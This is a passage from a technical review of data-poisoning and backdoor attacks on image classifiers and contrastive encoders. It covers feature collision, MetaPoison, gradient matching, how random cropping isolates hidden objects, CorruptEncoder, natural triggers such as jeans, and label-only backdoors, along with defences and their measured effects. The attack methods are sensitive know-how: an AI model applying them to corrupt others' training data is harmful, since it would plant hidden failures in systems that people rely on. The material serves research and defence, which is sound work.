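Averaging alone does little for a hidden object. If each of 50 frog photographs moves 8 per cent of the way towards the aeroplane in feature space, their average also moves 8 per cent of the way. Adding more photographs gives the network more training steps on the aeroplane but does not bring the poisons closer to it.

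Bullseye Polytope works best when the features are fixed, while *MetaPoison* attacks networks trained from random parameters. It simulates two steps of training on the poisons, checks how the target's label changes, and adjusts the pixels accordingly. It repeats this across 24 networks at different stages of training so that the poisons do not depend on one network. With 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it succeeded 40 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the network and the pair of classes. When the network was already trained, about 25 poisons among 50,000 images were enough for a 100 per cent success rate. The poisons did not collide with the target in feature space, so collision is not the only way to change a target's label.

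Gradient matching, the method behind Witches' Brew, is cheaper to compute. If the attacker could add the target to the training set with the label "frog", it would change the network's parameters in a certain direction. Gradient matching adjusts the poisons so that, with their correct labels, they change the parameters in nearly the same direction. As Chen and colleagues write it, the aim is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,\text{frog}\big) \;\approx\; \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(t),\,\text{frog}\big)$$

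where *f<sub>θ</sub>* is the whole network and *δ<sub>i</sub>* is the small change to base image *x<sub>i</sub>*. If only the final layer can change, each image's gradient for the frog score is a multiple of its features, and matching directions comes down to matching features. Feature collision is roughly that special case, and gradient matching extends the idea to all the layers.

An experimenter could also use the equation to test a hidden object before training any poisoned models, by computing the gradient for a frog photograph with an aeroplane in the background and comparing its direction with that of the gradient for the mislabelled target.

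Recent tests show how far these methods have moved beyond the overlay. In the table, the figures from Han and colleagues come from 20 trials at each of three limits on pixel changes.

| Method | Training | Poisons | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Final layer, dogs and fish | 1 | 100% | Shafahi and colleagues |
| Feature collision | Fixed features, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 15–35% | Han and colleagues |
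| Feature collision with 30% overlay | All layers of a trained network, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 53–60% | Shafahi and colleagues |
| Bullseye Polytope | Fixed features, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 95–100% | Han and colleagues |
| *MetaPoison* | From random parameters, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 40–90% | *MetaPoison* |
| Gradient matching | From random parameters, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 75–100% | Han and colleagues |

In the common tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues, however, Witches' Brew succeeded only 26 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10.

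Success rates also vary widely between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching to attack 100 aeroplane photographs, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the other nine CIFAR-10 classes. Over eight training runs per attack, the average success rate was 78.94 per cent, but 58.67 per cent of the attacks worked in every run and 17.44 per cent worked in less than 40 per cent of runs.

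To predict which targets are easy, Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks and recorded how consistently each test image received its correct label during training. The attack succeeded 47.28 per cent of the time on the most consistently recognised aeroplanes and 93.83 per cent on the least. The least consistently recognised group includes images that clean networks often get wrong anyway, so not all of the difference is due to the attack. Shafahi and colleagues had found a similar pattern, with their success rate rising from 53 to 70 per cent when they targeted the 50 correctly classified aeroplanes with the lowest confidence. The pattern did not hold consistently on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of 200 classes. Xu and colleagues suspect that its 500 training images per class were too few for their measure to work.

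A single success with a hidden object would therefore not show much, because the network might have barely recognised the target aeroplane in the first place. A useful experiment would need many targets, including ones the network classifies easily. Hiding the object also conflicts with choosing a vulnerable target. A clear, typical aeroplane is probably the easiest to recognise after shrinking, but it is also likely to be the hardest to make the network misclassify as a frog.

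The number of poisons needed is another problem in ImageNet. One per cent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, or a tenth of the frogs. In a dataset of a thousand equal classes, as *MetaPoison* points out, a whole class is only 0.1 per cent of the data, so an attacker who poisons only frogs cannot reach 1 per cent. *MetaPoison* avoids this limit by spreading poisons over all the classes, which succeeded 40 to 50 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 with 10 per cent of the data poisoned. To hide an aeroplane this way, an attacker would have to put it into photographs with many different labels instead of only those labelled "frog".

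### Other views of the same object

Most of these tests used the same target photograph to make the poisons and to test the model, so they do not show whether the attack works on new photographs of the same object.

The attack works better when the attacker knows several views of the target. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this with cars photographed from all sides, matching the poisons to the average features of several views instead of the features of a single view. Without adding poisons, they reached a success rate of 49.56 per cent on views they had not used, an improvement of over 16 per cent on the single-view attack. They tested this with fixed features, which is the easier setting for the attacker.

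Chen and colleagues tested networks trained from random parameters. Gradient matching generalised poorly with one known view, but much better with ten views of the same car. With ten views, it succeeded on 82.40 per cent of the remaining views on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, compared with 90.13 per cent for their own method. Their method's advantage was larger on some other networks and averaged 19.49 percentage points across four. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, gradient matching succeeded on 48.41 per cent and their method on 56.16 per cent.

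The method matches the size of the gradient as well as its direction. A new view of the car has a gradient close, but not identical, to the average for the known views. A training step in the matched direction therefore also makes the wrong label more likely for the new view, and a larger step has a larger effect. This applies only to views whose gradients are close enough to the average, which is probably why a single photograph from one side does not work for every view of the car.

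The success rate of 54.92 per cent under changed backgrounds and lighting was measured on five everyday objects: a cup, a computer mouse, a tripod, a laptop and a keyboard. Chen and colleagues photographed each from different angles in two scenes. The attacker had ten photographs from each scene, and the test used the rest. The test therefore covered new angles but no new surroundings, and the rate might be lower in a place the attacker had never photographed.

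The attacker in this experiment also had a lot of control over the data. The poisons made up 0.5 per cent of the training set and all had the label the attacker wanted, so with 100 classes of similar size, they were about half of the pictures in that class. Single trials on the full ImageNet gave even higher rates, 99.21 per cent for a car and 100 per cent for the everyday objects, but one trial of each is too few to show how often the attack would work.

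Digital edits cannot easily replace the extra photographs. When making poisons by gradient matching, Chen and colleagues digitally altered the known target images to try to cover more of the variation in real photographs, but the success rate fell. They suggest that part of the poisons' effect was wasted on variations that do not occur in photographs of a real object. An attacker who pastes one picture of an aeroplane into many frog photographs, at different sizes and positions, would be relying on the same kind of digital variation, and would probably do better with photographs of the aeroplane from several sides.

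## What random cropping does with a second object

Image classifiers are usually trained on random crops of photographs rather than whole ones. Each crop is a randomly chosen rectangle, enlarged to full size, that keeps the photograph's label. If a photograph labelled "frog" has an aeroplane in the background, an occasional crop will show only the aeroplane but still be labelled "frog". That crop is almost the same as a mislabelled picture of the aeroplane, even though the whole photograph is labelled correctly.

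### The standard crop

To make a crop, the training software picks an area between 8 and 100 per cent of the photograph and a width-to-height ratio between 3:4 and 4:3. It cuts out a rectangle of that size and shape at a random position and resizes it to the network's input size, often 224 by 224 pixels. It makes a new crop each time the photograph comes up, so in 90 passes through the data the network trains on 90 different crops of the same photograph. This variety helps the network recognise objects at different sizes and positions.

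The method first appeared with the Inception network in 2015, and developers still use it. Chou (2026), in *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, calls it the de facto standard for training with or without labels and says the lower limit on area is perhaps the only setting people adjust. *Training-free Detection of AI-generated images via Cropping Robustness* (2025) also calls it standard for training without labels and a core part of training DINOv2, a widely used image model.

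Small crops matter most for a hidden object, because a large crop nearly always includes some of the frog. Chou found that TensorFlow produces more small crops than PyTorch. This is because TensorFlow picks the crop's height uniformly, whereas PyTorch follows the original description and gives every area within the limits the same chance.

The best lower limit also depended on how long training lasted. With PyTorch's version, networks trained for 30 passes did best with a limit of 25 per cent of the photograph, the highest Chou tried, while those trained for 300 passes did best with 5 per cent or less. People who train for a long time therefore have a good reason to keep the small crops that can isolate a background object.

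### How often crops miss the labelled object

*Re-labeling ImageNet* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a photograph labelled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence. A crop from one corner may contain only the barn, but training still treats "ox" as the right answer.

Yun and colleagues took 100 random crops from each of the 50,000 validation images and compared them with the boxes around the labelled objects. Eight per cent of the crops did not overlap the object. If the training photographs are similar, about 100,000 of the 1.28 million crops in each pass through the training set do not show the labelled object. Many of these crops probably contain only grass, sky or wall, so the share that shows a different ImageNet object must be smaller than 8 per cent. Yun and colleagues do not report that share.

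They also report that only 23.5 per cent of crops had an "intersection over union" above 50 per cent. This measure is the area shared by the crop and the object's box, divided by the total area they cover. It makes the labels look worse than they are. For example, a crop that covers 16 per cent of the picture and lies entirely inside an object filling half of it scores only 32 per cent, even though it shows only the labelled object.

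### A worked example

Suppose the frog photograph is a square with sides of length 1. The aeroplane spans 0.1 to 0.4 in both directions and covers 9 per cent of the picture. The frog fills the half beyond *x* = 0.5.

A square crop with sides of 0.4 can have its left edge anywhere from 0 to 0.6. It contains the full width of the aeroplane and stays clear of the frog only if that edge lies between 0 and 0.1, which has a probability of 1/6. The vertical position must also fall in a range of 0.1 out of 0.6 for the crop to contain the full height of the aeroplane. The two positions are independent, so the probability of a crop with all of the aeroplane and none of the frog is

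$$\frac{0.1}{0.6}\times\frac{0.1}{0.6}=\frac{1}{36}\approx 2.8\%$$

| What a crop of side 0.4 shows | Probability |
|---|---|
| The whole aeroplane and no frog | 1/36 (2.8%) |
| Part of the aeroplane and no frog | 3/36 (8.3%) |
| Neither object | 2/36 (5.6%) |
| At least part of the frog | 30/36 (83.3%) |

Square crops with a side of 0.4 are the most likely to isolate the aeroplane. Smaller crops tend to cut off part of it, larger ones tend to reach the frog, and no square crop with a side below 0.3 or above 0.5 can isolate it. If the crops are square and their areas are spread evenly between 8 and 100 per cent of the image, about 0.22 per cent of them, or one in 460, show the whole aeroplane without the frog. About 1.8 per cent show at least part of the aeroplane without the frog.

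With TensorFlow, which samples small areas more often, the chance of seeing the whole aeroplane alone rises from 0.22 to 0.34 per cent at the same lower limit. Raising that limit to 25 per cent of the area reduces the chance to zero for square crops, because their sides are then at least 0.5. A crop that is taller than it is wide could still just fit.

Fifty such photographs in a training run of 90 passes would produce 4,500 crops. About 10 of them would show the whole aeroplane alone, and about 80 would show at least some of it without the frog. An aeroplane directly above the frog's head would be harder to separate from the frog than one in a far corner.

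Cropping also undoes the shrinking. The aeroplane is about 67 pixels wide in a 224-pixel picture, but when a crop with sides 0.4 times as long as the picture's is scaled back up to 224 pixels, the aeroplane becomes 168 pixels wide and fills 56 per cent of the network's input. It may also regain some of its lost detail, because the software cuts the crop from the stored photograph, which often has more pixels than the network's input.

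Even when the enlarged aeroplane fills most of the crop, its features may be some distance from the target's, because its surroundings in the frog photograph differ from those in the target photograph. Volkov and colleagues cut 96,051 tight crops around single objects in the validation set, averaging a third of the original image's area. On these crops, accuracy was 33.5 points lower for EVA-02 and 32.3 points lower for DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. Including more of each object's surroundings recovered about 10 points, so networks evidently use surroundings to recognise objects.

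### How strongly the network learns from such a crop

The learning signal can be measured simply, as in the formula for feature collision, as one minus the probability the network gives to the label. When the frog is visible and the network is 98 per cent sure of it, the signal is 0.02. When only the aeroplane is visible, a trained network gives "frog" a probability near zero, so the signal is near 1, about 50 times as strong.

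This can make up for much of the rarity of these crops. For crops of side 0.4, the 1 in 36 that shows the aeroplane alone contributes about 0.028 to the average signal, while the 30 in 36 that show some of the frog contribute about 0.017 in total. The balance is less favourable to the attacker over the full range of crop sizes, where crops of the whole aeroplane contribute about 0.002 and crops that include the frog contribute about 0.019.

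The estimate assumes that the network can already recognize frogs. At the start of training, a thousand-class network gives each class a probability of about 0.001, so the signal is about 0.999 whatever the crop shows. The signal begins to vary with the crop only later, as the network learns from the ordinary frog images.

Common training settings, such as label smoothing, also change the numbers. With the usual setting of 0.1, label smoothing lowers the target for "frog" from 1 to about 0.90. If the network already gave a visible frog a 98 per cent probability of being a frog, training on that crop would slightly lower the probability, while the signal from the aeroplane crop would still be about 0.90.

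The signal applies to only one training step, and training on clean photographs of aeroplanes pushes the network the other way. Yun and colleagues consider a picture that appears equally often with two different labels. The loss is lowest when the network gives each label a probability of one half. By the same reasoning, if a fraction *q* of the views that the network cannot tell apart carry the label "frog", the probability it gives "frog" for those views settles at *q*.

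An ImageNet class has up to 1,300 clean training photographs. In the example above, 50 poisons produce less than one crop per pass that shows any of the aeroplane without the frog. If the network treats the hidden aeroplane like any other aeroplane, the poisons have almost no chance of making it label the aeroplane a frog. The attack would need the network to associate frogs with something specific to this aeroplane, such as its livery or the angle of its wings. A large network can memorise such details, but here it would have only about ten complete views to learn them from.

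### When the numbers favour the wrong label

Cropping produces lasting errors when the second object is common enough. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for 88 passes through the data, varying the minimum crop area. Smaller crops raised average accuracy but lowered it for some classes. A small crop of a car can look just like a typical photograph from the class "wheel", and networks trained on such crops learned to label wheels as "car".

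Those wheels occur naturally in the photographs, and they are a much easier case than the hidden aeroplane. Most photographs of cars show a wheel, so many crops labelled "car" show mainly a wheel, whereas the aeroplane would appear in perhaps 50 photographs.

Some of the apparent damage came from ImageNet's scoring. For the 50 classes that small crops hurt most, accuracy fell by 5 per cent under the original labels but by only 1 per cent when Kirichenko and colleagues accepted any of the labels from Beyer and colleagues' multi-label set. In many of these cases the network had named another object in the picture, or a class hard to tell apart from the original label. A successful hidden-object attack would count as an error under either scoring method, because the target photograph contains no frog.

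Kirichenko and colleagues argue that improving accuracy on wheels requires changing how the software crops cars. Changing the crops of wheels, as earlier work had tried, does not help. Their method, which adjusts cropping class by class in this way, raised accuracy on the affected classes by 2.5 per cent. Likewise, someone investigating why a network calls an aeroplane a frog would need to examine crops of the frog photographs, since the aeroplane photographs may have nothing wrong with them.

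### Giving each region its own label

Yun and colleagues' remedy is to label regions of a photograph instead of the whole. They run each training photograph once through EfficientNet-L2, a strong classifier trained on extra data. They skip the usual averaging over the grid of features, so the classifier produces separate class scores for each position in a 15 by 15 grid. During training, the software looks up the scores for the area a crop covers and turns them into probabilities, which replace the original label. A crop that shows only the barn then gets a label that is mostly "barn".

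The new labels raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 77.5 to 78.9 per cent. Labelling each region separately and allowing several classes both helped. Accuracy was 78.4 per cent when each region could have only one label, and 78.5 per cent when the labels covered the whole image but could name several classes. With one machine-made label for the whole image, accuracy stayed at 77.5 per cent. The network also relied less on backgrounds, and its accuracy on a test that pairs objects with misleading backgrounds rose from 25.9 to 34.6 per cent.

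With region labels, the crop that isolates the hidden aeroplane would probably be labelled "aeroplane" and teach the network the right answer. At 30 per cent of the picture's width, the aeroplane would cover about 20 of the 225 positions, which should be enough for a strong classifier to detect it. But the method can only assign classes on its list, so it would not identify Bob in a group photo. The labelling network might also make mistakes if the poison contains faint changes designed to mislead such networks. Yun and colleagues tested robustness with altered test images but did not try poisoned training images.

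*Spatial Consistency Loss for Training Multi-Label Classifiers from Single-Label Annotations* (Verelst, Rubenstein and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that needs no second network. In their example, cropping a photograph labelled "zebra" removes the zebra and leaves a giraffe. For each training photograph, the method keeps a map of the network's predictions at each position, averaged over earlier passes. It penalises predictions for a new crop that differ from the corresponding part of the map. It also stops treating a class as absent once the network's past predictions suggest it is present, because Verelst and colleagues think false "absent" labels can dominate the loss.

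This method has a weakness against poisoning that the separate labelling network avoids. The map starts with the photograph's label at every position, so it first marks the giraffe as "zebra", and only the network's own predictions can correct it. Training on clean photographs of giraffes should lead the network to make that correction. But if the network had already begun to associate one particular aeroplane with frogs, its predictions would put that mistake into the map.

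Adaptive label smoothing lowers the label's target probability during training as the crop removes more of the picture. In the hidden-object case, this would weaken the wrong label on the aeroplane without replacing it. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) extends the method to other image changes, such as erasing random patches, and finds that it helps mainly when one kind of change dominates training. Many current training recipes combine several kinds, so developers have little reason to adopt the method for accuracy alone.

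### Two crops of the same picture

In contrastive learning, cropping can link two objects without any label. The two views that training makes alike are random crops of one picture, usually with altered colours or some blurring. Training also keeps their features different from those of other pictures, and the result is an encoder, a network that turns an image into features. In SimCLR, a common method that Liu and colleagues used for most of their experiments, the loss for crops *i* and *j* of the same picture is

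$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(u_i,u_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(u_i,u_k)/\tau\big)}$$

Here *u* is the vector that the encoder and a small second network compute for a crop, sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and *τ* is a fixed constant. The sum runs over all the other crops in the batch. The loss falls as the vectors for crops *i* and *j* become more similar compared with the rest.

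If crop *i* shows a frog and crop *j* shows the aeroplane from the same picture, training pulls the encoder's features for frogs and for that aeroplane together. Someone later uses the encoder to train a classifier on a small set of labelled pictures. If the aeroplane's features now lie among those of the frogs, the classifier will probably label the aeroplane a frog, even though all its training labels were correct.

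Developers tolerate mismatched pairs because cropping is very useful. *The Efficacy of Semantics-Preserving Transformations in Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Ultrasound* (2025) notes that crops of 8 to 100 per cent of the image area can produce pairs that do not show the same object. Cropping was still the most effective of the standard image changes for the two object-recognition tasks. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) analyses the trade-off mathematically. Smaller crops make it easier to find matching content in different pictures of the same class, but they also make two crops of one picture more likely to show different things.

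### CorruptEncoder and PoisonedEncoder

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) built CorruptEncoder on these mismatched pairs in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*. The attack places an object from the class the attacker wants predicted in each background scene, along with a trigger, which is a small patch of random coloured pixels. If one crop shows the object and the other shows the trigger, training makes their features similar. A classifier built on the encoder then tends to give the attacker's class to any picture that contains the trigger.

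Zhang and colleagues calculate how often this happens. For a square crop of side *s*, let *p*₁(*s*) be the probability that it lies entirely inside the object, and *p*₂(*s*) the probability that it contains the whole trigger and none of the object. If *S* is the shorter side of the picture and all crop sizes up to *S* are equally likely, the total probability is

$$p=\frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

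In the earlier frog photograph, the frog is the object and the aeroplane takes the place of the trigger. A crop with side 0.4 lies inside the frog with probability 1/6 and isolates the whole aeroplane with probability 1/36. Either of the two crops could be the one with the frog, so the chance of getting such a pair is 2 × 1/6 × 1/36 = 1/108. This is lower than the 1/36 for a single crop in ordinary training, but there are no aeroplane labels at this stage to contradict the association.

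The attack succeeded most often when the object and the trigger had the sizes and positions that the calculation predicted would be best. This is good evidence that the pairs of crops cause the effect.

In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained encoders on 100 ImageNet classes with 650 poisons, or 0.5 per cent of the images. They had only three pictures of the target class to work from. They then trained classifiers for four tasks: the same 100 classes, another 100 ImageNet classes, pet breeds, and flowers. The table shows how often the classifiers gave test images containing the trigger the attacker's label, averaged over three trials.

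| Task | No attack | PoisonedEncoder, with trigger | CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 100 ImageNet classes | 0.4% | 76.7% | 96.2% |
| Another 100 ImageNet classes | 0.4% | 53.2% | 89.9% |
| Pets | 1.5% | 45.8% | 72.1% |
| Flowers | 0% | 44.4% | 89% |

The attack barely affected accuracy on ordinary pictures. For example, accuracy on the second set of ImageNet classes was 60.8 per cent with a clean encoder and 61.2 per cent with a poisoned one. SSL-Backdoor, an earlier attack that puts the trigger directly onto pictures of the wanted class, succeeded at most 14.3 per cent of the time on the same four tasks. According to Zhang and colleagues, SSL-Backdoor creates only a weak link between the trigger and the wanted class because both crops come from a picture of that class.

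CorruptEncoder works only when the test image contains its trigger, but the original PoisonedEncoder, like the 2018 proposal, needs no trigger. The PoisonedEncoder figures in the table come from a version with a trigger, which Zhang and colleagues used to compare the two attacks on equal terms. Liu and colleagues had already tested a version with a trigger on CIFAR-10's small images, with 1 per cent of the training data poisoned, and it succeeded 96.54 per cent of the time. The lower figures in the table may therefore be due as much to the harder dataset and the smaller share of poisoned data as to the method.

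For the original version without a trigger, Liu and colleagues joined one target picture to each of 50 pictures of the wanted class, using four arrangements. These combined pictures made up 1 per cent of the training images. They ran ten trials, each with a single target, for each combination of training set and task.

| Task for the later classifier | Encoder trained on CIFAR-10 | Encoder trained on Tiny ImageNet |
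|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects and animals | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Whether a person wears a face mask | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Land use in satellite images | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The attack also worked in 7 of 10 trials on the mask task when the encoder was trained on all of ImageNet. Ten trials leave a wide margin of error, but the effect is clearly real. The average similarity between the features of the target and those of the 50 other pictures rose from 0.183 to 0.689, where 1 means they point in the same direction. When Liu and colleagues adapted Witches' Brew to contrastive learning, it succeeded in at most 1 trial in 10.

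These are the best available results for placing an untouched target next to something else, but the target fills half the picture, making it far more prominent than intended in the 2018 proposal. A hidden aeroplane might fill only 9 per cent. A crop is much less likely to isolate the smaller object, and the attack weakened when Liu and colleagues used only cropped pieces of the two pictures. They did not test a small target in a natural background.

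### Keeping the two crops close together

Both attacks fail when training leaves out random crops, but the encoder also becomes much less useful. PoisonedEncoder's success rate fell to 1 in 10, while the accuracy of the classifier for everyday objects and animals, using an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, fell from 71.5 to 39.1 per cent. CorruptEncoder's success rate fell from 89.9 to 2 per cent, and accuracy fell from 61.2 to 31.1 per cent. When training kept the crops but removed all other image changes, CorruptEncoder's success rate was still 69.3 per cent, so the crops are the main cause of its success.

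Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise called localized cropping. The software makes the first crop as usual, enlarges that region slightly, and takes the second crop from within the enlarged region. The two crops then usually show the same things, so one rarely contains the object while the other contains the trigger. The results depend on how much the software enlarges the region.

| Enlargement of the first crop's region | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Attack success rate |
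|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random crops | 61.2% | 89.9% |
| 0.5 | 61.0% | 84.1% |
| 0.3 | 58.5% | 17.1% |
| 0.2 | 56.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 55.7% | 0.8% |

An enlargement of 0.2 stopped the attack almost completely but lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. A clean encoder's accuracy fell nearly as much, from 60.8 to 56.2 per cent, so developers would lose accuracy even if nobody had poisoned their data. ContrastiveCrop, which tries to keep both crops on the important part of a picture, did not reduce accuracy but did not stop the attack either. The part it identified as important included both the object and the trigger.

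Localized cropping should also weaken PoisonedEncoder, since two nearby crops will often fall within the same half of a joined picture. Pairs that straddle the join would still show part of each half. Zhang and colleagues tested the defence only on their own attacks.

Ordinary supervised training compares each crop with a label rather than with another crop, so keeping two crops close together would not help. The nearest equivalent would be to discard crops that miss the labelled object. This requires bounding boxes, which ImageNet has for fewer than half of its training photographs.

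## Experiments with objects that really occur together

PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder combine objects by editing pictures, but ordinary photographs already show objects together, such as tigers behind fences and dogs next to people in jeans. Several experiments have tested what networks learn from such photographs. The strongest results come from photographs with false labels, but the 2018 proposal does not use false labels.

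### Finding triggers in ordinary photographs

In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet and Open Images for everyday objects that could act as backdoor triggers without anyone staging or editing a photograph. Open Images contains about 1.7 million photographs with human-checked labels for the objects in each one.

They turned each dataset into a graph, with a point for every class and a line between two classes that share at least 15 images. The more images two classes share, the greater the weight of the line. A useful trigger shares many images with many classes, so it should lie near the centre of the graph. Wenger and colleagues tried four standard measures of centrality. The one with the most consistent results was betweenness, which for class *i* is

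$$c_i=\sum_{j\neq i\neq k}\frac{\sigma_{jk}(i)}{\sigma_{jk}}$$

Here *σ<sub>jk</sub>* is the number of shortest paths between classes *j* and *k*, and *σ<sub>jk</sub>*(*i*) is the number of those paths that pass through *i*.

They then chose classes that often share images with the trigger but rarely with each other, because the network might otherwise associate the attacker's label with some other object in the picture. They kept a trigger only if it had at least five such classes, each with 200 images without the trigger and 50 with it. They also excluded people and body parts as triggers, since these appear in so many photographs that they would set off the backdoor by accident.

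Many candidates remained. In ImageNet, jeans appear with mopeds, photocopiers and Siberian huskies; chain-link fences appear with tigers and toucans; and doormats appear with loafers and several breeds of dog. In Open Images, the most central triggers were wheels, jeans and chairs.

The ImageNet graph is less reliable because it depends on the machine-made region labels from Yun and colleagues. Wenger and colleagues chose the confidence threshold for these labels by checking 20 images by hand, according to the final version of their paper, *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*. At that threshold, the labels included 14 objects that were not there and missed 16 that were. There were also an average of 2.9 labeled objects per ImageNet image. Volkov and colleagues found more than one class in only a third of validation images, and those images would need to average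 nearly seven classes each to bring the overall average to 2.9.

### What the networks learned

Wenger and colleagues created the backdoor by giving the attacker's label to every photograph that contained the trigger. A husky next to a pair of jeans might be labelled "photocopier", while huskies without jeans kept their correct label. The team started with a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, replaced its final layer and retrained the last three layers on ten classes. Poisoned images made up 20 per cent of the training data.

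The table gives averages over three triggers and several choices of the attacker's label. Trigger accuracy is how often the model gave that label to test images containing the trigger.

| Training data | Open Images: ordinary accuracy | Open Images: trigger accuracy | ImageNet: ordinary accuracy | ImageNet: trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 79% | 0% | 81% | 0% |
| Central trigger, classes may overlap | 58% | 63% | 59% | 71% |
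| Central trigger, classes rarely overlap | 72% | 68% | 70% | 58% |

The backdoor worked in most test images, although it lowered ordinary accuracy on Open Images by seven percentage points. Wenger and colleagues note that an earlier dataset, which researchers had photographed by hand, gave 84 per cent trigger accuracy and 89 per cent ordinary accuracy. But its trigger was always the same brightly coloured sticker, whereas jeans vary in colour, size and position. The natural triggers also worked when the model had more classes to distinguish. With ten unpoisoned classes added to the ten poisoned ones, trigger accuracy for jeans in Open Images was still 63 per cent.

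These results show that a network can learn to base its answer on a secondary object in a varied, unedited scene, so a hidden object does not have to fill the picture to affect the answer.

### Removing two-thirds of the poisons

Wenger and colleagues tested four defences on the networks with natural backdoors. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from the trained network, identified the attacker's label in 16 per cent of them. The other three look for poisoned images. STRIP found 4.0 per cent of them, activation clustering 9.7 per cent and spectral signatures 65.0 per cent.

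The spectral signatures defence protects the network much less than its detection result suggests. When Wenger and colleagues removed the images it had flagged and retrained the network, the attack's accuracy fell by only 4 per cent on average. This is partly because many poisoned images remain. If 20 of every 100 training images are poisoned and the defence removes 13 of them, 7 of the remaining 87 are still poisoned, or about 8 per cent. Removing clean images by mistake would raise that share.

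The final version of the paper adds a fifth defence, SentiNet, which identifies the part of a picture that determines the network's answer. The regions it highlighted included part of the trigger in 56.9 per cent of test images, ranging from 28.0 per cent for wheels to 82.6 per cent for chairs. Wenger and colleagues describe this as a best case because they told the method which images and which label to examine, whereas a real auditor would have to find those first.

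An object hidden in a correctly labelled image would probably be harder to find than these poisons. A husky labelled "photocopier" looks very different from the other pictures in its class, whereas a frog with an aeroplane behind it still looks mostly like the other frogs.

### The labels were false

In the backdoor experiments, nothing about a husky suggests the label "photocopier", so the jeans are the only consistent evidence the network can use to fit it. In the 2018 proposal, however, the network can already fit the label using the frog.

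Another attack changes only the labels. In *Clean-Image Backdoor*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) studied multi-label networks, which decide separately for each class whether it is present. Their attacker works for a company that labels images and cannot alter the images themselves. The attacker chooses a combination of objects that already occurs in the data, such as a person, a car and a traffic light, and changes the labels of every image that contains all of them. Deleting "traffic light" from those labels teaches the network to miss traffic lights when a person and a car are also present. The same method can make the network report a truck that is not there or mistake a car for a truck.

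On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, changing the labels of 1.5 per cent of the images made one network miss the traffic light in 89.1 per cent of test images with the combination, and another in 96.1 per cent. These figures include only images that an unpoisoned network had labelled correctly. Average precision over all classes fell by half a point or less, so an ordinary accuracy test would be unlikely to reveal the attack. After further training on 5,000 clean images, the attack still succeeded 65 per cent of the time.

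Combinations of fewer objects worked better than combinations of many. Chen, Lou and colleagues explain that images with only some of the chosen objects keep their correct labels, so the network learns the right answer from them. Ordinary aeroplane photographs would similarly counteract an attempt to hide an aeroplane.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) argues that combinations of classes are unsuitable as triggers when each image has only one label. The results with jeans and fences suggest that this claim is too strong if the attacker has another record of which objects appear together. The paper's own single-label attack relies on false labels, which it assigns according to a simple pattern in the bottom-right corner of the image.

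### Background objects as cues

Networks learn from secondary objects even when all the labels are correct. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) lists backgrounds, textures and co-occurring objects among the well-known shortcuts of image classifiers. Researchers call the link between a cue and a label a spurious correlation when the cue predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it.

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reviews several hundred ImageNet images for which networks relied heavily on something other than the labelled object. One cause was a second object that often appears with the labelled one, such as the people in photographs of sports. Another was a labelled object so small that the network used the rest of the scene instead.

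*Corner Cases* (2025) gives more direct evidence. The researchers painted over the labelled object and had trained networks classify what remained. For some classes, including snorkel, volleyball and canoe, the networks still often gave the original label from the surroundings alone. A hidden object would likewise have to produce the label when the labelled object is absent.

Multimodal language models also use companion objects. *SpurLens* (2025) used GPT-4 to generate 32 possible cues for each of 100 ImageNet classes, then compared how well models recognised the labelled object with and without each cue. For the tench, a freshwater fish, the largest gap was 18.0 percentage points for LLaVA 1.6, with fishing rods as the cue, and 5.3 points for GPT-4o mini, with reeds. Choosing the largest of 32 gaps exaggerates the effect somewhat, but the differences between models suggest that the photographs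 alone do not determine which cues a model uses.

Most of these cues are common in their class, but fifty poisoned images would put the hidden aeroplane in at most about 4 per cent of a class of 1,300 frog photographs. Evidence about rare cues is therefore more relevant.

### How rare a cue can be

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few correctly labelled training images from one class. They measured how often adding the same pattern to a test image raised the network's predicted probability of that class by more than 1/(number of classes). When the pattern was strong random noise covering the whole image, altering one to three of at least 50,000 training images was enough for a clear effect.

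This measure can rise without any answer changing. In a ten-class task, an increase from 1 to 12 per cent counts even if another class still has 80 per cent. Small patterns in one place generally had less effect than noise spread across the picture, which fits the earlier estimate that a small object would affect the features less than an overlay.

Yang and colleagues also tested natural photographs from NICO++, a dataset that records both the object in each photograph and its setting, such as autumn, water or rock. In each trial, they removed every training image with one setting, then put back a few from a single class. They then tested whether the network mistook other objects in that setting for that class, such as calling a bear in autumn an aeroplane when the only autumn pictures in training showed aeroplanes. Ten correctly labelled photographs significantly increased such errors in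 five of nine trials.

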